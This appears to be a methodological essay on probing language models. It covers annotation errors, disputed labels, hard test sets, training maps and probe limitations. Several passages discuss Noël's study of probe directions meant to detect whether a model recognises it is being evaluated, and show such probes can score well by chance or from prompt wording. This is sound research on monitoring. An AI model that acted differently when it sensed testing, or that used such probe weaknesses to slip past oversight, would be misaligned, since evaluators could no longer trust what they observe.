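The noun tag on *book* is a plain annotation error. Annotators who looked at the sentence again would correct it.

In *Noam likes his car*, *his* could be a determiner, because it fills the same slot as *the*, or a pronoun, because it refers to a person. *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?* (Plank, Hovy and Søgaard, 2014) uses this sentence to show that linguists can have good reasons for either tag, so neither is a mistake. The guidelines for a corpus have to specify one, and the choice is a convention.

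A label can also be doubtful because competent readers understand the text differently. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) reports that raters were divided over whether swatting something necessarily involves force. Guidelines could require one answer, but that would mean prescribing how people should understand their own language.

A labeling convention can create hard examples when it depends on context. If the guidelines always call *his* a pronoun, the probe learns this from a few examples, and the word counts as easy under the most-frequent-tag rule. But in *Noam goes out tonight*, another example from Plank and colleagues, *out* can be an adposition (the class that includes prepositions) or a particle. Suppose the guidelines make it a particle after certain verbs and an adposition everywhere else. The rarer use then goes into the hard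 set. The control setup's training data includes examples of that use, but the extrapolation setup's doesn't, so there the probe has to guess a label that the guidelines could have set differently.

### How a hard set collects errors

Labeling errors can be heavily concentrated in a hard set. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 tagged words have wrong labels, and that the hard set contains the 800 words whose label is not the word's usual one. Most of the errors will be among these 800, because most words in a text have their usual tag, so an error normally replaces a usual tag with an unusual one. Suppose also that 180 of the 200 errors are in the hard set, and that a probe recovers the true tag of every word.

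| | Words | Wrong labels | Score of the flawless probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard set | 800 | 180 | 77.5% |
| All other words | 9,200 | 20 | 99.8% |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 98.0% |

A researcher who saw only the scores would conclude that the probe struggles with unusual tags, although it makes no mistakes. The labels are wrong for 2% of all the words but for 22.5% of those in the hard set. If the 20 labelling errors among the other words are cases where the annotator gave the usual tag to a word in an unusual role, the hard set is also missing the examples that the researcher wanted.

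In general, if *e* is the share of wrong labels in the data, *c* the share of those errors that fall into the hard set, and *h* the hard set's share of the data, the flawless probe scores

1 − *ce*/*h*

A stricter definition of "hard" can therefore increase the share of mislabeled words in the hard set. If the researcher cuts the set to 400 words and 170 of the label errors remain, a probe that classifies every word correctly will score only 57.5%.

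The size of *c* depends on the hardness score. Selecting by sentence length should hardly concentrate label errors in the hard set, unless annotators get careless in long sentences. Selecting by a trained probe's loss concentrates them heavily, because a wrongly labelled example has a high loss whenever the probe predicts a different label. Some of the "mistakes" in Kunz and Kuhlmann's loss-based hard set are therefore presumably correct answers. Pointwise usable information has the same weakness as a hardness score.

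### Wrong and debatable tags in real text

The English Web Treebank, which much of this research uses, contains errors. According to an older Universal Dependencies description, two people annotated a limited portion of the dependencies, one person annotated each of the rest, and later corrections improved consistency. The part-of-speech tags came mainly from automatic processing, "with very limited hand-correction". The change log in Universal Dependencies' *UD English EWT* lists corrections of wrong tags in versions 2.1, 2.2 and 2.4 and in the release after 2.5, but doesn't give the number of corrected tags. Kunz and Kuhlmann probed version 2.5, which lacks the last of these corrections.

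*Are UD Treebanks Getting More Consistent?* (2023) cites two studies of UD version 2.5 across languages. One found that part-of-speech tags were relatively consistent within most languages. The other found that English datasets differ in how they annotate compounds and clausal subjects, which were among the 20 most inconsistently annotated relations in the whole collection. Consistent labels can still be wrong, since an automatic procedure can make the same mistake every time.

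Even a low error rate could matter for the most-frequent-tag results. If 1% of the tags were wrong and the other proportions matched the invented example, the flawless probe would score about 89% on the hard set and 99% overall. That 10-point gap is nearly as large as the 11 points that Kunz and Kuhlmann's control lost at the layer where it lost least. The real effect is likely to be smaller, because their hard set probably also contains many words that never occur in the training data, which would lower the share of wrong tags in it. An effect of this size can't explain the 35 points lost at the worst layer.

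Plank and colleagues tried to measure how many disagreements about tags are errors. They asked annotators with linguistics degrees to tag newspaper text, transcribed speech and Twitter posts, with 500 sentences or tweets of each kind tagged twice. The annotators used 12 broad tags and had no guidelines for difficult cases. In all three kinds of text, they disagreed about the same distinctions, such as whether a word was an adposition or a particle (*get out*), an adjective or a noun (*stone lion*), or a determiner or a pronoun (*my house*). Random mistakes would not produce this pattern.

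To separate errors from debatable cases, Plank and colleagues searched newspaper text for identical strings of words in which the same word had different tags. Such variation may come from genuine ambiguity or from inconsistent tagging, as Meurers explains in *Detecting Errors in Corpus Annotation*, so they had three linguists with doctorates judge whether each tag was plausible in its context. Only about 20% of the conflicting tags were real errors, or less than 2% of all tags. When Plank and colleagues showed ten of the debatable cases to nine members of linguistics faculties, the faculty members disagreed on eight.

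If errors are a fifth of the conflicts and less than 2% of all tags, the other four fifths, the debatable cases, are at most about 8% of all tags, which is as large as the entire hard set in the invented example. These figures come from annotators working without guidelines, and a finished treebank follows conventions that settle many of these cases. But the conventions only determine which label is used, so a hard set may still consist largely of words that could reasonably have had another tag.

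### Disagreement that more ratings do not remove

Annotators can at least follow guidelines when they tag parts of speech. For judgements about meaning, researchers often ask several people and take the majority vote or the average. This assumes that there is one true answer and that the raters' errors are random.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this assumption on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and showed every pair to 50 people, who moved a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable raters and unusable pairs, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

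For each pair, they fitted two models to most of the ratings and held back ten ratings to test which model predicted better. The first model was a single bell curve, the shape expected if raters made chance errors around a true answer. The second could combine several bell curves. Most pairs had a single peak, but in 20% of pairs the second model included another peak with more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra peaks usually improved the prediction of the held-back ratings. The raters of these pairs had split into groups, and collecting more ratings would measure the split more precisely but not remove it.

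More context did not reduce the disagreement either. In a separate experiment, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 when raters judged words alone to 0.41 when they saw the words in a sentence and 0.56 when they saw them in a whole paragraph. When asked only whether boating implies picnicking, raters mostly agreed that it may or may not. When they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that it did not, and a smaller group stayed neutral. Fatigue from judging longer texts could account for some of the extra variance, but it should scatter the ratings without creating separate peaks, and the evidence for separate peaks was stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words.

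A hard set for an inference task is likely to include many pairs on which annotators disagree. The gold label for such a pair is the majority answer, either among people in general or only among the few who happened to label the original dataset.

### Human ceilings, and probes that exceed them

Researchers can estimate the effect of doubtful labels by having people check a sample of the test set. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) uses ten probing tasks on sentence vectors, five of which take their labels from an automatic parser. For each of these five, one linguistically trained author checked 200 test sentences and counted how many the parser had labelled correctly. The share of correct labels estimates the accuracy a probe would score if it always gave the true answer.

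The table compares the ceilings with three kinds of sentence vector. The first is the average of the static embeddings of a sentence's words. The other two come from recurrent networks, one trained to translate English into German and the other to reproduce the output of the parser that supplied the labels.

| Task | Ceiling | Averaged words | Translation | Parser output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of the syntax tree | 84.0% | 37.1% | 52.3% | 63.8% |
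| Top-level phrases | 84.0% | 68.1% | 82.2% | 89.6% |
| Tense of the main verb | 85.0% | 89.1% | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| Number of the subject | 88.0% | 82.1% | 90.9% | 95.1% |
| Number of the object | 86.5% | 79.8% | 89.5% | 95.1% |

Several scores are above the ceiling. Each ceiling is based on only 200 sentences, so its margin of error is about 5 points, which could explain the smaller excesses but not the 95.1% for subject number. If 12% of the labels are wrong, a probe that scores 95.1% must have agreed with the wrong label on at least 7.1% of the sentences, or about 60% of the mislabeled ones. Conneau and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to imitate the parser's errors.

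Random labelling errors lower the score of a probe that predicts the correct labels, but a probe can learn systematic errors and score higher by repeating them. On a hard set full of systematic errors, the probe that best imitates the annotation tool would score highest. The part-of-speech tags in the English Web Treebank are mainly automatic, so they may have the same problem.

In three other tasks, the probe must detect whether a sentence has been altered. Conneau and colleagues had crowd workers judge 1,000 sentences per task, and the majority vote matched the labels in 98.0% of cases for swapped neighbouring words, 85.0% for clauses in reversed order and 81.2% for replaced words. Some altered sentences still sound natural. In *I didn't come here to undermine you*, for example, *undermine* was replaced with *reunite*. Readers accepted the new sentence, which counted as an error, while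 a probe on an untrained network matched the label. That probe labelled 83% of all sentences as altered, so its success on this one means little. The swapped sentences of Papadimitriou and colleagues avoid this problem because their labels record only which noun is the subject, however sensible the sentence sounds.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's data raise a similar concern. On 100 SNLI pairs, the majority label from a new, larger group of raters matched the original label 79% of the time, while a BERT model fine-tuned on SNLI matched it 89% of the time. The model had probably learned habits of the original annotators, although converting the raters' slider positions into three labels may also have lowered their agreement.

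### Doubtful labels in the training data

The control setup trains a probe on hard examples as well as easy ones, so doubtful labels can also distort what the probe learns. In *Difficult Cases*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014) studied this with a classifier that uses two measures of word relatedness to decide whether a word is semantically new in a text or connected to an earlier word. Twenty people had annotated every item, and the researchers defined difficulty by agreement. Items were easy if at least 17 people gave the same answer, or at least 18 if that answer was "new". Items with a smaller but visible majority were hard, and those on which each answer got between 9 and 11 votes were very hard.

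| Training data | Accuracy on easy items | Accuracy on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| Easy and hard | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| Easy, hard and very hard | 76.1% | 65.0% |
| Hard | 62.0% | 62.6% |

Adding the hard items to the training data lowered accuracy on easy items by 1.7 points and raised it on hard items by 1.1. Training on hard items alone gave lower accuracy on both. The resulting classifier labeled every item "new" in 24 of 25 runs and still scored 62.6% on the hard items, so none of the other classifiers had learned much about them.

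Unreliable labels on the hard examples can make the control accuracy too low. Training on these examples may help the control probe little or even harm it, which shrinks the gap between control and extrapolation accuracy. A small gap could then be mistaken for successful extrapolation when neither probe had usable hard examples to learn from.

### Maps of training behaviour

Having 20 people annotate every word is rarely affordable. A cheaper way to find suspicious labels is to watch how a model learns them. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, record the probability *pₑ* that a model gives to an example's gold label at the end of each pass *e* through the training data. With *E* passes, they compute two numbers:

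confidence = μ = (1/*E*) Σ *pₑ*

variability = σ = √((1/*E*) Σ (*pₑ* − μ)²)

Confidence is the average probability of the gold label, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability. The table shows three invented examples over four passes.

| Probabilities of the gold label | Confidence | Variability | Region of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.07 | easy to learn |
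| 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.35 | ambiguous |
| 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | hard to learn |

Plotting the two numbers against each other gives a map of the dataset. The model's answer keeps changing on the ambiguous examples. On the hard-to-learn ones, its answer is stable but contradicts the label. One hard-to-learn example comes from WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about everyday situations. Amy's handwriting is meticulous and Cynthia's is sloppy, and the question is which of them was careless. The gold label is *Amy*, even though Cynthia is the one with sloppy handwriting.

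To test whether wrong labels end up in the hard-to-learn region, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, choosing examples that had been easy, and retrained the model. The flipped examples then had much lower confidence. A simple classifier given only confidence separated flipped from untouched examples perfectly in a balanced test. Given only variability, it reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 70%.

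They then ran this classifier on the original labels. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 examples in WinoGrande and 15,000 of about 500,000 in SNLI. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the gold labels or the classifier's output.

| Dataset | Flagged examples that were mislabelled or ambiguous | Unflagged examples that were mislabelled or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 67% | 13% |
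| SNLI | 76% | 4% |

The flags are clearly informative, but they miss many doubtful examples. If 13% of the unflagged examples in WinoGrande are doubtful, the classifier missed about 5,000 and found around 20. In SNLI, it would have missed about 19,000 and found about 11,000. These estimates are rough because the samples are small, and WinoGrande had only 31 flagged examples to draw from. Artificially flipped labels on easy examples are probably much easier to detect than the mistakes people make, which tend to happen where the right answer is not obvious.

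About a quarter to a third of the flagged examples had correct, unambiguous labels, so deleting every flagged example would also remove good examples that were difficult for the model.

### The layer at which an answer settles

Confidence can show that a model gives a label low probability, but not why. To look for the reason inside the network, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, used a measure called prediction depth. It relies on a nearest-neighbour probe at each layer, which has no weights to train. The probe finds the 30 training examples whose vectors are closest to the given example's vector and returns their most common label.

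The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which all the probes, up to the last, agree with the network's final answer. Suppose a network with six layers answers "verb", and the neighbours vote as follows:

| Layer | 0 (input) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | noun | noun | verb | noun | verb | verb | verb |

The depth is 4. The vote for "verb" at layer 2 doesn't count, because the next layer reverses it. The definition uses the network's own answer, whether or not it matches the gold label.

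Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on each set of images, every time with a different random 90% of the data. Each image was therefore in the training data for most networks and in the held-out validation data for the others, which gives it two average depths. Validation depth measures how early the network settles on an answer without having seen the label. Training depth measures how early it groups the image with others of its gold class, after training has pushed it towards that label. The combination separates different kinds of difficulty, here with their examples from the class "bird":

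| Validation depth | Training depth | Interpretation | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | birds in flight against a blue sky, which resemble airplanes |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

When an image that resembles another class is held out of training, the network settles on an answer in its early layers, and that answer is confident and nearly always wrong. If the image is in the training data, the early layers still favor the wrong class, and the network switches to the labeled class only in its last layers. For an ambiguous held-out image, the early layers don't clearly favor any class, so the network settles on an answer in its later layers, and that answer often changes with the random seed.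 A single hardness score, such as the loss, would rank a bird that looks like an airplane and a blurred bird as equally hard.

Images that were simply mislabelled belong in the same group as images that look like a different class. In another experiment, Baldock and colleagues gave 40% of the training images random labels. The probes in the early layers still assigned many of the mislabelled images to their original class, and the wrong labels became the usual prediction only in later layers.

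For the ostrich type, the early layers can be more reliable than the network's output. On the 100 most extreme examples, the full network was right 25% of the time and the nearest-neighbour probe at layer 4 was right 98% of the time. The selection favours this result, because a low training depth already means that the early layers place the image near its gold class.

### What the two diagnostics cannot decide

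A treebank that tags *man* as a verb in *The old man the boats* is correct, but a tagger will probably predict a noun with high confidence. On a training map, this example would have low confidence in the label and low variability. It would also have low validation depth and high training depth. A wrong noun label on *book* in *They book the early flight* would produce the same pattern. In both cases the model confidently predicts a tag that contradicts the label, and someone has to read the sentence to tell which is right. Baldock and colleagues put mislabelled and visually confusing images into one category for this reason.

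Prediction depth is also difficult to apply to probing. Baldock and colleagues studied image classifiers trained on the labels in question. They expected their results to hold for other tasks but did not test this. A probed language model has never been trained on part-of-speech labels, and its weights are frozen, so its vector for *book* is the same whether or not the example is in the probe's training data. There is therefore no training depth to compare with the validation depth. To make the comparison on a treebank, a researcher would have to fine-tune a separate model for tagging, many times on different subsets, and then apply the resulting categories to the frozen model.

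Training maps transfer to probes more easily because a probe has its own training history. But they cover only training examples, so mapping the test examples requires a separate training run that includes them. If the same kind of probe produces both the map and the final score, removing low-confidence examples removes the ones that this probe gets wrong, so its accuracy rises whether or not the labels were bad.

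### Relabelling, more annotators and label distributions

Label errors are easy to find when they are concentrated among the hard words. In the invented example, an annotator who rechecks only the 800 hard words finds 180 of the 200 errors after reading 8% of the data. Correcting these errors moves most of the 180 words to the easy set. The other 620 hard words really do have an unusual tag.

The annotator should not see the old label or the probe's prediction, and should check the examples scored as correct as well as those scored as wrong. Checking just the apparent mistakes can only raise the score, and it misses any annotation errors that the probe has learned to reproduce, because those count as correct.

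A second annotator catches most random slips. If two people each mislabel 2% of words independently, both will be wrong on only 0.04%. A second annotator does not fix misunderstandings that both people share, or settle debatable cases. Adding more annotators also does not make up for a lack of training. When Plank and colleagues collected five tags per word from untrained crowd workers, the majority vote matched the experts on only 79.5% of the words.

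For text that readers understand in different ways, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue that the whole distribution of answers should replace the single gold label. A model's score is then the cross-entropy between the two distributions,

−Σ *q*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

where *q*(*y*) is the share of people who chose label *y* and *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model gives it. A lower score is better. Suppose 60% of readers accept an inference and 40% reject it. A probe that predicts 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.97 bits, which is the best possible result for this example. A probe that predicts 0.99 and 0.01 scores 2.67 bits. Accuracy against the majority label would rate the two probes as equal. Since the best possible score is higher for disputed examples, a comparison between easy and hard sets should subtract it first.

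Estimating the distribution of human ratings takes dozens of ratings per example, but most datasets have between one and five. A probe trained on single labels is also unlikely to reproduce that distribution. In Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's test of fine-tuned BERT models, the cross-entropy with the human ratings was 0.37, compared with the 0.03 that chance variation would have produced. They counted only pairs on which the model agreed with the majority of raters, so the models gave the right answer with the wrong degree of certainty.

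Label distributions work better for examples that annotators disagree about than for examples whose labels follow a convention. Even if linguists split evenly over whether *his* in *his car* is a pronoun, a probe trained on a treebank that always labels it "pronoun" should predict that label with near certainty, and should not be penalized for doing so. For conventions, it is fairer to accept either analysis or to make sure that the training data include examples of the rule.

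### The case against dropping disputed examples

The quickest remedy is to delete every example on which annotators disagree. This leaves reliable labels, but it may also remove the examples that are hard for interesting reasons. Annotators disagree about *out* in *goes out* because English particles and adpositions are difficult to tell apart, and a test of whether a model represents that distinction needs such cases. Plank and colleagues recommend keeping systematic disagreements for this reason, and suggest that guidelines written to suppress them bias models towards one linguistic theory.

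Beigman Klebanov and Beigman give an example of what researchers could have learned from a deleted case. One of their texts uses *deck* to mean an observation deck. The dictionary-based measure of relatedness connected it to *buy*, because *deck* can also mean a packet of illegal drugs and *buy* can mean to bribe. Most annotators saw no connection. The case shows that the classifier's input includes rare meanings of a word but no information about whether they fit the context. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman found this flaw by comparing what the classifier learned with and without the disputed items.

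Such cleaning can also make training data less useful. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained models on different thirds of WinoGrande and tested them on both its validation set and a separately collected set of similar questions.

| Training examples | Validation set | Separate test set |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Lowest confidence (hard to learn) | 77.9% | 87.2% |
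| Highest variability (ambiguous) | 78.7% | 87.6% |
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |

The third of the training data that the model found hardest to learn was more useful than a random third, even though it presumably contains most of the wrong labels. In Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's experiment, however, hard training items were almost useless. The two studies define difficulty differently, one by how hard the model finds an example and the other by how much people disagree about it. An example that is hard for a model still has a dependable label to learn from if people agree about it completely, but not if 20 people split almost evenly.

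Deleting examples because a model's predictions don't match their labels is riskier for a hard test set than deleting them because annotators disagree. A researcher can avoid most of the damage by removing only the label errors that a blind second reading confirms, and by reporting accuracy separately for words on which annotators agree and words on which they don't. If a probe fails on unusual tags even where all annotators agree, the labels are not the cause.

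## What a low score on the hard set shows

A probe that finds the subject of *The chef chopped the onion* but not of *The onion chopped the chef* has probably relied on the nouns. It is tempting to go further and conclude that the model's vectors don't encode grammatical role. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The gold labels in the hard set are correct.
2. The hard set differs from the easy set only in that the shortcut no longer works.
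3. The easy examples were enough to teach the probe the general rule.
4. The probe can express that rule.

If all four premises are true, a probe with access to the property would have passed, so a failure means the vectors don't contain it. If any premise is false, the low score may have another cause. A blind second reading catches most wrong labels, but the other premises are harder to check.

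When their probes failed to extrapolate, Kunz and Kuhlmann concluded only that they had found no evidence that the probes use linguistic knowledge. This is a claim about the probes, not the representations. They add that even when extrapolating, the probes did better than random guessing, so they extracted some useful information.

### Harder examples and unfamiliar ones

Hard examples often also differ from easy ones in topic, vocabulary or source. A probe can lose accuracy just because the test data are unfamiliar, which is called distribution shift. Two studies changed the source of the test data without selecting for difficulty, and their results give an idea of how much accuracy a probe can lose from distribution shift alone.

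In *Dive into the Chasm*, Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024) used 25,492 arguments about eight topics, such as gun control and nuclear energy. They trained linear probes on seven language models and one set of static embeddings. The test data covered the same topics as the training data in one condition and new topics in the other. The scores are F1 averages in which every label counts equally. An item is unseen if it does not occur in the probe's training data.

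| Task | Change on new topics | Unseen items, same topics | Unseen items, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | −0.5 points | 14% | 19% |
| Dependency relations | −1.2 points | 15% | 22% |
| Named entities | −4.5 points | 35% | 49% |
| Stance (for, against or neutral) | −11.0 points | not reported | not reported |

New names explain only part of the drop in named-entity scores when the topic changes. In the five models for which Waldis and colleagues give separate figures, scores on new topics fall by about 3.5 points for names that also occur in the training data and about 3.8 points for unseen names. The rest of the 4.5-point overall drop comes from the larger share of unseen names in new topics. A change of topic lowers tagging scores by almost nothing, so a large drop on a hard tagging set is unlikely to come from topic alone.

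A larger model does not remove the problem. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost 7.2 points on average across the four tasks, compared with 4.6 for the much smaller ALBERT. Most of Llama's loss came from the stance task, where its score fell from 66.8 to 44.2.

In the other study, *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) tested whether probes can grade essays by language learners. They used 6,049 essays from nine corpora in seven languages, and vectors from seven models with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters. They first drew the training and test essays from all nine corpora, then withheld one corpus at a time from training and tested on it. They measured agreement with the recorded grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large mistakes more than small ones. The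 baseline used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

| Predictor | Test essays from the same corpora | Test essays from an unseen corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Probes (average) | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Surface baseline | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Difference | 0.141 | 0.043 |

Difficulty cannot explain the drop, because leaving a corpus out of the training data does not make its essays harder to grade. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes learned features of the corpora, such as topic and language, instead of a general measure of proficiency.

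The grades are another possible cause. In one Portuguese corpus, the grade is the level of the student's course. In one English corpus, 37 judges compared essays in pairs, and the researchers converted the ranking into grades. A probe that learned one standard perfectly would still disagree with the other. The distribution of grades also varies. About 96% of the Italian essays have one of two lower-middle grades, while 76% of the essays in that English corpus are above both. Kappa tends to be lower when the grades cover a narrow range, so testing on one corpus at a time may reduce it even if the probe's errors stay the same size. The fall in the surface baseline is consistent with both explanations.

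To separate the effect of difficulty from that of an unfamiliar source, a researcher needs easy examples from the same source as the hard ones. Suppose a probe trained on easy newspaper sentences scores 95% on other easy newspaper sentences, 88% on easy web sentences and 70% on hard web sentences. The change of source then lowers the score by 7 points, and difficulty lowers it by another 18. Without the score on easy web sentences, the whole 25-point drop would look like the effect of difficulty.

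### A property that is present but outweighed

Even if the hard set is fair, a probe trained on the easy examples may not learn the general rule. For example, a representation might have just two numbers for each noun. The usual-role number is +2 for a noun that is normally a subject and −2 for one that is normally an object. The actual-role number is +1 if the noun is the subject of the current sentence and −1 if it is the object.

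| Sentence | Noun | Usual role | Actual role | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chef chopped the onion | chef | +2 | +1 | easy |
| | onion | −2 | −1 | easy |
| The onion chopped the chef | onion | −2 | +1 | hard |
| | chef | +2 | −1 | hard |

A linear probe computes

score = *w₁* × (usual role) + *w₂* × (actual role)

and answers "subject" if the score is positive. With *w₁* = 0 and *w₂* = 1, it classifies all four nouns correctly. The vectors therefore encode the role perfectly, and the probe can express the rule.

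On the easy examples, however, many other weights work just as well. A minimum-norm probe uses the smallest weights, measured by *w₁*² + *w₂*², that give every training subject a score of at least +1 and every training object a score of −1 or lower. Regularisation pushes a probe towards small weights, and so does gradient descent that starts from zero. Here the condition is 2*w₁* + *w₂* ≥ 1, and the smallest solution is *w₁* = 0.4 and *w₂* = 0.2. The sum of squares is 0.2, compared with 1 for the general rule. For *onion* as a subject, the score is

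0.4 × (−2) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6

so the probe answers "object". It gets every conflicting example wrong and scores 0% on the hard set.

If the strengths are swapped, so that the usual role has strength 1 and the actual role has strength 2, the weights become 0.2 and 0.4, the same noun scores +0.6, and accuracy on the hard set is 100%. The vectors contain the same information in both cases. The extrapolation score depends on which feature is stronger, so it measures how prominent the property is compared with the shortcut, not whether it is present.

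Training on a mixture of easy and hard examples can fix this. A minimum-norm probe that classifies both kinds correctly must have weights 0 and 1. But many training methods allow a few errors in return for smaller weights, and the resulting probe then depends on the proportions of easy and hard examples. The next table describes a probe trained to minimise the average squared difference between its score and the correct label (+1 or −1), plus 0.1 × (*w₁*² + *w₂*²).

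| Hard examples in training | Weight on usual role | Weight on actual role | Score for *onion* as a subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.39 | 0.20 | −0.59 (wrong) |
| 1% | 0.29 | 0.39 | −0.20 (wrong) |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.68 | +0.39 (right) |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.91 | +0.91 (right) |

The result changes when just under 2% of the training examples are hard. At 1%, this probe would fail in the control setup as well as the extrapolation setup, even though the vectors contain the answer. A low control score therefore doesn't show that the information is missing, particularly if hard examples are rare in the training data.

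Training data can matter just as much for real vectors, which have thousands of dimensions. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied difference-in-means directions meant to show whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. He wrapped the same task texts in different wordings, some announcing an evaluation and some describing ordinary use. Two directions from the same pair of wordings but different texts were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Directions from different pairs of wordings had a cosine of only 0.37, even though all the pairs expressed the same contrast.

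### Rules that the probe cannot express

A probe may also fail because it has the wrong form. For example, a linear probe can't detect a property that depends on whether two numbers in the vector have the same sign, however many examples it is trained on. Adding a hidden layer can solve this, but it also makes it easier for the probe to learn the task on its own.

Diego-Simón and colleagues consider three possible reasons why their structural probes make errors on distant and deeply nested links. The training data consist largely of links between adjacent words, which could bias the probe towards short links. The model may encode syntax non-linearly, in which case any linear probe would distort it. Or the model may not represent the structure accurately. Only the third reason would make the low score a finding about the model.

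The Polar Probe helps a little here, because it uses the same vectors and training sentences as the structural probe but handles distance better. When only the Polar Probe finds a link, the vectors must contain usable information about it, so missing information doesn't fully explain the structural probe's error. When both probes fail, all three explanations remain possible.

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest training probes on generated sentences with long and deep links, and trying probes that do not rely on straight-line distance. The generated sentences would need some variety, because a probe trained only on sentences like *The mouse by the cat moves*, where the subject is always the second word, could learn the position instead of the syntax. Testing the probe on a construction absent from its training data would expose this.

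They also note that a suitable prompt before the sentence might produce richer vectors. If so, a model that scores low in one context might pass in another.

### False positives and false negatives

Kunz and Kuhlmann accept that a probe may fail because it "focused on other features", since an unlimited number of features can approximate the same labels. They still defend hard test sets because they consider false positives, where a probe seems to find a property that is absent, more dangerous at present than false negatives, where it misses one that is present. Ordinary probing tends to overestimate what a representation contains, because a probe can learn a task even from random embeddings.

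A stricter test changes how informative each result is. Suppose a researcher tests 100 properties, and a model encodes 50 of them. The pass counts below are invented.

| Test set | Encoded properties that pass | Other properties that pass | Share of passes that are correct | Share of failures that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 62% | 91% |
| Hard | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 86% | 69% |

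Passing the hard set is more convincing evidence that a model encodes a property, such as grammatical role, than passing an easy set. But failure is less convincing on the hard set, which makes it a poor basis for claiming that a model lacks a property, such as the ability to recognise an evaluation. That claim would need a test that rarely misses the property when it is present.

### What a high score shows

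A pass on the hard set also has limits. A researcher may want to infer both that the vectors contain the property and that the model uses the property when producing text, but these are separate claims.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether syntactic probe scores predict behaviour. For each of their 32 models, they measured how much of the correct syntax tree a probe recovered from BLiMP's acceptable sentences, and how often the model assigned a higher probability to the acceptable sentence in a pair than to the unacceptable one. They used three probes: the structural probe, a variant with extra constraints (the orthogonal probe), and one that predicts each word's head. If the probes measure knowledge that the models use, models with higher probe scores should also favour the acceptable sentence more often.

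| Probe | Change in pair accuracy for 10 points of tree accuracy | *p*-value | Adjusted share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | +1.3 points | 0.117 | 5% |
| Orthogonal | +1.3 points | 0.157 | 4% |
| Head word | 0.0 points | 0.998 | none |

None of these relationships is statistically significant. Among the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, only anaphor agreement (whether a word such as *himself* matches the noun it refers to) gave a significant result, and only for two of the probes. Agarwal and colleagues give this result little weight. They had also trained a control probe on a non-syntactic task, predicting similarities between static word embeddings, and its scores still correlated with accuracy on irregular word forms.

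The comparison across models may still have missed a modest relationship, because it has just 32 data points and the models' overall pair accuracies all lie roughly between 78 and 86%. The comparison within models avoids that problem. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets of pairs, the researchers checked whether the probe recovered better trees for pairs the model judged correctly. Only 8 of the 67 sets showed a significant difference in this direction for at least five models.

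On the difficult pairs, where the probe's success on the key link and the model's choice mostly matched only 40 to 60% of the time, the right comparison is with two unrelated outcomes, and their match rate isn't always 50%. If the probe finds the link in 60% of sentences and the model chooses correctly in 70%, unrelated outcomes match in

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%

of cases. If both succeed 90% of the time, the figure is 82%, so even a high match rate can mean very little.

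These results show that a good parsing score is weak evidence of good grammatical behaviour. They do not show that the probes' trees are wrong, because a model might choose between two verb forms using information that is separate from the tree, or the tree might matter for other sentences. Agarwal and colleagues recommend testing behaviour directly to measure a model's syntactic knowledge. To show that a model uses what a probe detects, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output, as Giulianelli and colleagues did with their recurrent network.

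Sometimes a high score isn't good evidence that the vectors contain the property. The 400 test prompts in Noël's study of evaluation awareness are either artificial multiple-choice questions, labelled "testing", or real user requests, labelled "deployment". A classifier that only counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, helped by words such as *choices* in one group and *write* in the other. Noël then built directions by the published method but randomly reversed the sign of each training difference, which removes any consistent information about evaluation. Across four models and two prompt formats, these directions still averaged 70 to 116% of the published scores. One reason is that the method reports the best result from dozens of layers, so chance alone can produce a fairly high score.

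### Controls for each premise

Each premise has a control that can reveal whether it is false.

| Premise | Control | Sign that the premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are correct | Blind second reading of the hard set | Accuracy rises with the corrected labels |
| Only the shortcut changes | Equal label proportions in both sets; easy examples from the hard set's source | Accuracy recovers with equal proportions, or drops on those easy examples |
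| The easy set teaches the rule | Control setup; a few hard training examples | Accuracy on the hard set rises |
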